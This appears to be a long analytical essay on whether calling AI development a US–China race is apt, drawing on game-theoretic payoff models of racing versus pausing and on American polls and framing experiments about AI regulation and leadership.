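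A race needs a finish line, and Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* what the countries were racing towards. AI is a set of methods with many uses, so it's unclear what would count as winning. *Against racing to AGI* also casts doubt on whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others.

Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up can speed up its competitors too. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But other companies now knew that the approach was effective, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Leads can last longer in technologies that depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A few countries have stayed ahead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment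 for decades for this reason, so chip controls are a more plausible way to keep a lead than secrecy about software.

The best argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI could improve itself, so a small lead would keep growing. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this. Their expectation is hard to check, and the self-improvement argument has become more pressing now that employees of AI companies are asking for ways to pace automated AI research.

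A lead is less valuable in an arms race without a finish line, and countries have more room for agreements because they can limit weapons without settling who is ahead. However, Grace (2023) points out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the comparison is incomplete, since one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI could be the AI.

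The AI Action Plan promises victory "Just like we won the space race". The moon landing gave that contest a clear ending, but Drexel notes that it brought no direct military or economic benefit. The plan promises both benefits as well as a clear victory. The comparison also leaves out the cooperation between the rivals. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* recalls that the rivalry helped to produce the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the two superpowers signed while still competing to reach the moon. *Against the new space race* objects that the image makes technology look like a zero-sum game and puts pressure on governments to regulate less.

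### When racing pays, and when it doesn't

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show what people assume when they call AI a race. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely scores 10 points, losing to the other country scores −10, and an uncontrolled AI scores −90 for both. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. If both race, each has an even chance of building it first.

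In the first table, whoever builds the system has a 5% chance of losing control of it. A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points. Each cell gives the American score and then the Chinese one.

| 5% risk of losing control | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14). The same is true for China, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause isn't stable, because each country would gain by breaking it.

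The second table changes only the risk, to 20%.

| 20% risk of losing control | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Racing alone now scores −10, so a country that expects its rival to pause will also pause. A mutual pause is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing scores −18 if it races and −26 if it pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

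This example follows the 2026 blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If winning is a gain of W and catastrophe is a loss of D, the first game turns into the second once the risk exceeds W ÷ (W + D), which here is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the risk would have to exceed 50%. One commenter thought some leaders might see it that way, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

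In a footrace, speeding up doesn't endanger everyone, and a runner who stops will lose. Anyone who calls AI a race without qualification therefore assumes that the first table applies. Hegseth made this assumption explicit when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI's goals don't fully match people's. Evidence could support or undermine this claim about the size of the risks, but the word "race" makes it sound like a fact about the situation.

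Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. However bad losing the race would be, it wouldn't turn the second table into the first, because neither country loses if both pause. But a worse loss does make it harder for each country to trust the other enough to pause. In the second table, pausing is the better choice if a country is at least 44% sure that its rival will pause too. If losing took away 20 points instead of 10, it would have to be at least 55% sure.

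We can't tell which table is right from the fact that both countries are speeding up. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry isn't evidence that the horses are worth having. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are increasing investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe, and explains it with a model in which each tries to move before the other. The second table also allows for this behavior, since fear of a racing rival is enough to keep both countries racing.

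Formal models give different answers partly because they offer countries different choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The paper's basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so governments can choose how carefully to proceed but not whether AGI is built. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It argues that if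 superintelligence would bring decisive military power, as supporters of a race believe, racing for it makes war and loss of control more likely.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for two selfish states to pause. In their model, each state chooses once and cannot respond to the other. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

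For two equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable if

C ≥ ½ × (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage (1 means the winner takes everything) and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that races against an equal that pauses wins about 82% of the time. Even so, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual race is also stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

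A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier, so if the loser still received 30% of the benefits, the threshold for C would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. If one state is ahead, the threshold rises. When the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, the state that is behind won't agree to pause until C reaches about 2.8, because racing is its best chance of catching up. The American lead that Drexel wants could therefore make a mutual pause less likely, although a large enough lead would let the United States pause on its own.

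The pause in this model is temporary. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence. The results therefore show when states would delay superintelligence to make it safe, not when they would give it up. They also depend on the generous assumption that a pause removes the danger completely.

Governments' decisions also depend on how much harm they expect. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, American polls, Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international safety summits of 2023 and 2024. Trump has since revoked the order, and little of this evidence concerns what Chinese leaders believe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

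The model also leaves out verification, or how each country could check that the other is keeping its promise. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without it a moratorium could fail even if it served both sides. A state that secretly raced against an honest rival would usually win, and because each chooses only once, the rival couldn't detect the cheating and respond. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but better algorithms are much easier to hide. The Perry World House authors think traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

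The greater the danger, the less reliable inspections have to be. At the 20% risk in the second payoff table, a country had to be only 44% sure that its rival was pausing. At 12%, just above the point where a mutual pause becomes stable, it would have to be about 81% sure. Inspections that left each side 70% sure that the other was pausing could therefore sustain a pause at 20% risk but not at 12%.

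## Does talk of a race with China change what people want?

Governments may weigh the payoffs of racing and pausing, but voters may hear only that there is a race and that China could win it. Politicians who use the race to argue for speed presumably expect it to make voters want more investment and fewer rules. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test of this in 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, which published the results in January 2019 (GovAI 2019). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and kept a sample of 2,000, chosen to match the US adult population in gender, age, race and education.

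### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Everyone first read one sentence stating that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other three groups read a different short article.

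Readers of the nationalist article learned that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It ended with a leaked memo in which a national security official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. These readers therefore saw an explicit analogy as well as a description of a race.

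The article on the risks of an arms race warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".

The common-humanity article contained the same warning, word for word, but ended with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He thought that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization unless people learned to manage the risks, but also that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

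Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. The investment statement was that the United States "should invest more in AI military capabilities" to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The cooperation statement was that the United States "should work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were common safety standards and joint work between research laboratories.

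The percentages in this table come from GovAI's *Appendix B*. The average score runs from −2 (everyone strongly disagrees) to 2 (everyone strongly agrees). It can be calculated from the published answers by giving people who said "don't know" the average of the other answers, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

| Text after the opening sentence | People | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Average score for investing more | Agree with cooperating |
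|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% |

#### What fell by 27%

The article on risks reduced the share of people who agreed with the investment statement by only three points, from 49% to 46%. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, reports that the article reduced agreement by 27%, which a reader could easily take to mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

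The 27% refers to the average score, which fell by about 0.17 points, or 27% of the control group's 0.61. This percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%.

The drop is about 0.16 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 that Sopory and Dillard estimated for the average advantage of a metaphor over literal wording. The effect was this small although the article contained a whole paragraph about nuclear escalation and a warning of world war. The article seems to have increased opposition more than it reduced support, since the share who disagreed with investing more rose by six points.

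Even this effect is uncertain. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a drop this large in about two of every hundred experiments. But Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three articles against the control on two statements, and the probability of at least one false positive among six can be as high as one in four. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, they corrected for repeated testing in other parts of the survey, but they report no such correction for this experiment. They registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't have chosen which comparisons to make after seeing the results.

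People who read the common-humanity article, which closed with Hawking's words, scored almost the same as the control group on support for investment, even though they read the same warning about uncontrollable weapons as the group that read Musk's words. The difference between the two groups must therefore come from the closing quotations or from chance. Musk blamed competition between countries, which the investment statement proposed to continue, while Hawking blamed poor preparation and ended hopefully. People may also have trusted one man more than the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the speaker and the message changed together.

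#### Everyone had already read about a race

Even the control group read that an arms race was beginning, and both statements they rated mentioned the arms race again. The experiment therefore compares messages about how to respond to a race. It can't show how opinion would differ if people had read nothing about one.

This matters most for the nationalist article, which had no detectable effect. Race talk may not increase support for military AI, or the opening sentence may have already increased it in all four groups, leaving the article little to add. The result still suggests that politicians whose audience has already heard about the race gain little from a longer argument for winning it, even one that mentions the Manhattan Project. The margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 6 points, so the article could have raised support for investment by up to 5 points without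 the study detecting it.

Zhang and Dafoe's sentence is a good starting point for testing the race image. One group would read it unchanged, and another would read only that the United States and China are investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and the other listed purposes. This keeps the facts about spending and removes only the arms race. With about half of people in favour of more investment at the start, the test would need about 4,400 people per group to reliably detect a shift of 3 percentage points. Groups of 500 can reliably detect a shift of about 9 points.

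The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and it measured views on military spending. Someone might want the armed forces to have better AI than China's and still want companies to slow down or submit to safety tests.

#### Wanting both investment and cooperation

People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, which suggests that they didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites. About half of the sample agreed with each statement, so many people must have agreed with both.

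GovAI reports that 29% of cooperation supporters also supported investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation, which implies a share close to the 48% who supported investment in the whole sample. Also, some people agree with almost any statement they read, which could hide part of a real conflict between the two policies.

Among people who read about the risks of an arms race, the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe took this as a sign that the article made the policies seem more incompatible, and suggested that future messages explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and even with a correlation of −0.12, people's answers about investment barely predict their answers about cooperation.

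The arms race didn't stand out from other AI problems either. In another part of the survey, people rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage five problems drawn from a list of thirteen. Preventing a US–China arms race from escalating scored 2.52 out of 3, the same as making sure AI diagnoses diseases accurately and almost the same as preventing bias in hiring (2.54).

### A small pilot on conflict

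A more recent experiment tested the opposite idea, that imagining a conflict makes people more hopeful about cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study of 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong, an online community that often discusses AI risk.

About half of the participants first imagined being president of the United States during a crisis. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China planned to give it control of many systems, including military ones, within days or weeks. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and they had to decide whether to authorize it. All participants then estimated the probability of four events in the next 100 years.

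| Event | No scenario | Conflict scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| They allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| They mutually and robustly pause AI development | 13% | 19% |
| They move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04. With about 21 people in each group, one or two unusually optimistic participants could account for much of the difference. Someone who is optimistic about inspections will probably also be optimistic about a pause, so the four results are not independent. The pilot also gave the comparison group no neutral exercise, so any long task about the two countries might have had the same effect.

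Above all, participants were forecasting, and expecting a pause is not the same as wanting one. Of those who read the scenario, 38% still ordered the strike, which would be about eight people.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has compared race language with a description of AI that leaves the race out. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judge hypothetical policies whose features vary at random. The experiment measures which kinds of AI regulation people prefer, not how they react to talk of a race. In the paper's survey, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa. The public in both of the supposed rivals, China and the United States, is therefore among the most supportive of regulation, at least when the question is general and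 mentions no drawbacks.

### How much people care about leading

Polls can't show whether talk of a race changes opinions, but they can show how many people already want their country to lead. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

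Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

The question didn't mention China, but in the questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2026), people compared American and Chinese AI immediately before answering it. This could have made them think of leadership as a contest with China, which may account for some of the 43%.

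A year earlier, the research organization RAND got a figure that looks much higher. It asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND reported that 72% chose 6 or higher and concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a "must-win" contest.

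A 6 is barely above the middle of the scale, so "crucial" is too strong for much of that 72%. Only 44% gave a 9 or a 10, almost the same as the share who picked the top two answers in Pew's survey. The two polls probably found similar opinions but used different cutoffs.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and again 72% gave at least a 6. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from rivalry with China in general rather than from fears about AI. If so, a speech about the AI race may work mainly by reminding people of a rival they already distrust, and might have the same effect if it were about ships or satellites.

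#### Leading compared with other goals

People rate competing with China well below some other goals for AI. In the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, slightly less than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with countries like China on AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Slightly more said the same of promoting innovation, while eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control and a similar share wanted workers protected. Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to care about competing.

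A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups, also found that copyright protection and limits on AI were both more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign has a direct interest in copyright law, but the Associated Press and NORC, which do not, found a similar gap.

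These ratings still don't show what people would choose if they couldn't have both. A family can call both healthy food and cheap food important without giving up either, so they might rate healthy food higher and still buy the cheap food.

### What people choose when leading has a price

The strongest evidence that many voters would risk losing the AI lead comes from the polling company Change Research, which surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority, when made to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead, chose stricter rules even if this potentially meant ceding the lead to China. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them supported it than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China. Swartz is the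 company's head of product and names no outside sponsor.

Change Research had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025. A majority in every party preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. The Republican majority may have weakened since then. But the change of wording is an equally good explanation, because losing ground to China may sound worse to Republicans than companies becoming less competitive.

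The March 2025 survey also found majority support, again across parties, for maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress. Many respondents must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead.

An older poll appears to show much stronger support for caution. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution on AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

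This wording favours caution because it described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Many people who chose it may want to be tough on national security more than they want to slow AI. In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats.

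The institute's other question on China came closer to offering a choice between policies. Half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage in the AI race to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. But people who chose the first option didn't have to accept losing the race, because under that option America was ahead and would use its lead to hold others back.

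In earlier polling by the institute, 8% of Americans wanted to accelerate AI development when the alternative was slowing it down because of the risk of a catastrophe. The rise from 8% to 23% may mean that mentioning China makes speed more attractive, but the evidence is weak because the alternatives and the samples also differed. An experiment could test this by including the words about outpacing China for a random half of participants.

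#### Slowing down and falling behind

Support for caution looks weaker when slowing down could mean falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to value a lead over other countries.

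The Change Research question produced a majority for stricter rules, but the Politico question didn't produce clear support for slowing down, even though it named the gravest possible danger. Most people may see safety rules as something companies can follow while they keep working, and slowing down in a race as losing. Alternatively, the public debate in September, when Trump was rejecting calls for a slowdown because of China, may have changed opinions since April. The two polls also questioned different people.

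Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, rejected the reasoning behind the race. She couldn't understand why the country should have to do something just because "they're doing it". Her objection resembles Grace's story of the Trojan horses, in which a rival's hurry isn't evidence that the prize is worth having.

### How these answers fit together

The table sets out what each poll asked people to give up.

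| Poll | What people judged | Price mentioned | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of the US leading in AI | None | 43% extremely or very important | Republicans 54%, Democrats 34% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of the US leading in AI, from 0 to 10 | None | 72% at 6 or more, 44% at 9 or 10 | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | A careful approach or the fastest possible | Perhaps not being first | 75% of both main parties for the careful approach | No difference |
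| Change Research, March 2025, in Swartz | Stricter rules at home | Less competitive companies | Majority for stricter rules | Majority in each party |
| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | Stricter rules | Potentially ceding the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against |
| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Slowing down to reduce the risk to humanity | Potentially falling behind | Split | Trump voters keener on a lead |

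A campaigner for faster development could quote RAND, and a campaigner for regulation could quote Change Research, and both would be reporting real opinions. Some people hold both goals. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, about 80% of adults rated human control highly and a little under 50% rated competing with China highly. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a quarter of adults must have rated both highly.

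In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow development down. They saw more of a role for government in restricting AI than in promoting it. People can consistently want both to outpace China and to slow development if China slows down too, or if American companies can go more slowly and still stay ahead.

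Some people may also think safety rules would barely slow AI development, and so choose the rules over the lead without expecting to lose it. Change Research asked about "potentially" ceding the lead, which is compatible with that belief. People might answer differently if told that China would certainly overtake the United States.

Relatively few Americans think the United States has a lead in AI to lose. In Pew's survey, 12% thought it was more advanced than China, 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead wouldn't see "ceding the lead" as a real loss. That could make it easier for them to choose stricter rules, or it could make them want to catch up.

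Race talk may have contributed to this belief. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans to rate one country's AI research against that of other industrialized countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research as above average or the best in the world, and 53% of those asked about China said the same. These figures aren't comparable with Pew's, because Pew asked people to compare the two countries directly, but Americans were already inclined to think highly of China's AI. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up could be responsible. A politician who warns that China is winning might therefore increase support for investment while making "protecting our lead" a less convincing reason to oppose regulation.

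### Regulation, pausing alone and pausing together

The evidence suggests that most people still support regulating AI when a question raises the prospect of losing ground to China. The Change Research polls raised it and found a majority for stricter rules, while polls that leave China out find roughly two-thirds in favour of more regulation. Mentioning China may still reduce support by several points, particularly among Republicans. Nobody can tell from separate polls, because none of these pollsters asked a random half of their participants the same question without mentioning China.

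Support for the United States pausing alone is much less certain. The 51% to 68% who supported a pause in the polls described earlier were not asked to choose between pausing and keeping up with China. The Politico question comes closest to that choice, and respondents were split. But the question was about slowing down, which could mean anything from longer safety tests to a complete stop. Pausing while China carried on would be a larger sacrifice than most kinds of slowing down, so support for it may well be lower than in the Politico poll.

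A pause by both countries would remove much of the reason to fear falling behind, and it may be stable if the danger is great enough. The 2018 cooperation statement is the closest these studies come to measuring support for such a pause. In the control group, 49% agreed with it and 16% disagreed, even though it said cooperating might mean giving up some American advantages. But the statement was about common safety standards, a much milder policy than a pause, and more than a third of the group took no side.

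People's support for a joint pause probably also depends on whether they think China would keep its word. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people put the chance that the US and China could cooperate at 48% on average for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and at 40% for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. A pause would require far more trust than either. Race talk could therefore reduce support for a joint pause by making China seem less trustworthy, even if people remained just as worried about AI. These questions come after the arms-race articles in the questionnaire, so the data could show whether the nationalist article made people more pessimistic about cooperation.

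## How do these comparisons fare against other ways of describing AI?

Instead of comparing AI to a species, a rival or a race, people arguing about AI policy can list its possible benefits and harms, describe something that has already gone wrong, or focus on an issue voters already worry about, such as jobs. Researchers have tested these plainer messages more often than comparisons. In four experiments, they randomly assigned people to read different texts and then asked for their views on policy. We can use the results to estimate roughly how much a metaphor could change those views. If a whole article about the dangers of AI changes policy support by only a few points, a single metaphor probably won't do much more.

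### Listing benefits and dangers

One of the four used a metaphor only as a label for its message. In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults and compared a "Pandora's box" message with a "social progress" message. Communication researchers use "Pandora's box" to describe stories about technology getting out of control, but the participants read nothing about a box. One group read a literal sentence saying that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A second group read a sentence saying that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

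Everyone then said how strongly they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (most opposed to AI) to 4 (most supportive). The average was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 among people who read about progress, 2.41 among those who read about danger and 2.55 among those who read both sentences.

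Only the difference between the progress and danger groups was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). Each sentence seems to have moved opinion by about a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. Reliably detecting a change that small would take nearly 1,600 people per group, and the study had about 480. The control group had also read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which is similar to the phrase in the Monmouth poll that may have made people imagine a hostile machine.

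Some participants also saw pictures. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants. It was lowest (2.22) among people who read about danger and saw menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Some of this 0.48-point gap may be due to chance. The experiment had 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of 16 groups that size. But most people would have predicted these two extremes, so pictures that match a message probably do strengthen it a little.

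One sentence may be too little to change many minds. In May 2024, another team gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article, read by 829 people, described how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another, read by 877 people, described the harm AI could do in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI.

On 7-point scales, the article about dangers reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. (The same two figures appear in the results for a different question, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying mistake.) The article about dangers also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. The article about benefits had no detectable effect on that rating.

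Judging by the reported p-value, the 0.21-point shift is roughly 0.12 standard deviations, which would raise support for a policy from 60% to about 64%. Views on regulation changed less than general support for AI, perhaps because most people already considered regulation important. The difference also suggests that people don't see enthusiasm for AI as a reason to leave it unregulated.

The experiment may have inflated these effects because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't remove anyone from the control group. If the three groups started the same size, this rule and the researchers' other checks removed over a third of the people assigned to each article. Those who remained were presumably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

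#### Beliefs move further than policies

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's effect on the environment. Some participants read that AI saves energy, for instance by making buildings more efficient. Others read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read neither message. The messages came from either a scientist or a journalist.

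These texts changed beliefs about AI's effect on the environment a great deal, but they changed support for regulation only about a fifth as much. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores mean that AI will be good for the environment, the positive message raised the average by 21 points and the negative one lowered it by 29. On a scale of the same length, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the negative message and fell by 4.2 points after the positive one.

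According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). It passed the usual threshold only when the message came from a journalist, which may be chance, since the messenger made almost no difference to other answers. The rise after the negative message was significant (p = 0.027), but only by a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054. Brodeur and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, so their choice of test was legitimate, but the evidence is borderline under either test.

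The positive message raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, almost four times as much as it lowered support for regulation. The message was about energy-saving buildings, so readers could easily connect it with the subsidy. To use it to form a view on regulating AI companies, they had to add premises of their own, as people do when they hear AI called a new species.

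### Fear and hope

The fourth experiment is the only one that asked about a pause. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because criminals or governments misused them or because people lost control of them. One article discussed only the danger, a more hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce it, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

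The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the highest support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People supported the pause more if they felt more afraid and less if they felt more hopeful.

Regulation followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal AI agency modelled on the FDA. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Further research could test whether hopeful articles increase support for regulation more than the others do.

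The hopeful article may have worked because it gave readers a reason to think that rules could reduce the danger, rather than because of the emotion it evoked. Its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective, and people who felt more afraid also tended to support regulation more. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so it can't show whether a frightening article with an added paragraph about effective rules would have done just as well. The student also warned that the study tested too many things without firm predictions. With about 300 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more in support for a policy.

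If belief in a remedy matters this much, comparisons that make AI seem unstoppable will waste part of the fear they create.

### The same facts in different words

In all four experiments, the different texts also gave people different information. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. They rewrote published articles about language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and about programs that recommend films or products. Each article had two versions, one that described AI in human terms and one that avoided doing so. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

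The analysis covered 718 people who read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Another 97 people read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

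Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if a text has an effect with how likely they are if it has none. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also be evidence of no effect. When the researchers combined the results for both kinds of AI, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no difference between the two styles, and the other was inconclusive.

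People who read about catastrophe did change their minds on some questions. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Hou and colleagues measured these changes by comparing each person's answers before and after reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which may explain part of the fall in confidence. The result about society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same.

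This study is the closest anyone has come to testing a description of AI against a literal control, and it suggests that content matters more than style. But the result may not apply to stronger comparisons. Saying that a model "thinks" is so common that readers may hardly notice it, while "AI is a new species" also implies a history and a danger. A study of this size could also miss a difference between the two styles of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is the size of the effects in the other experiments. The researchers did not ask about regulation or a pause.

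### Which message people choose

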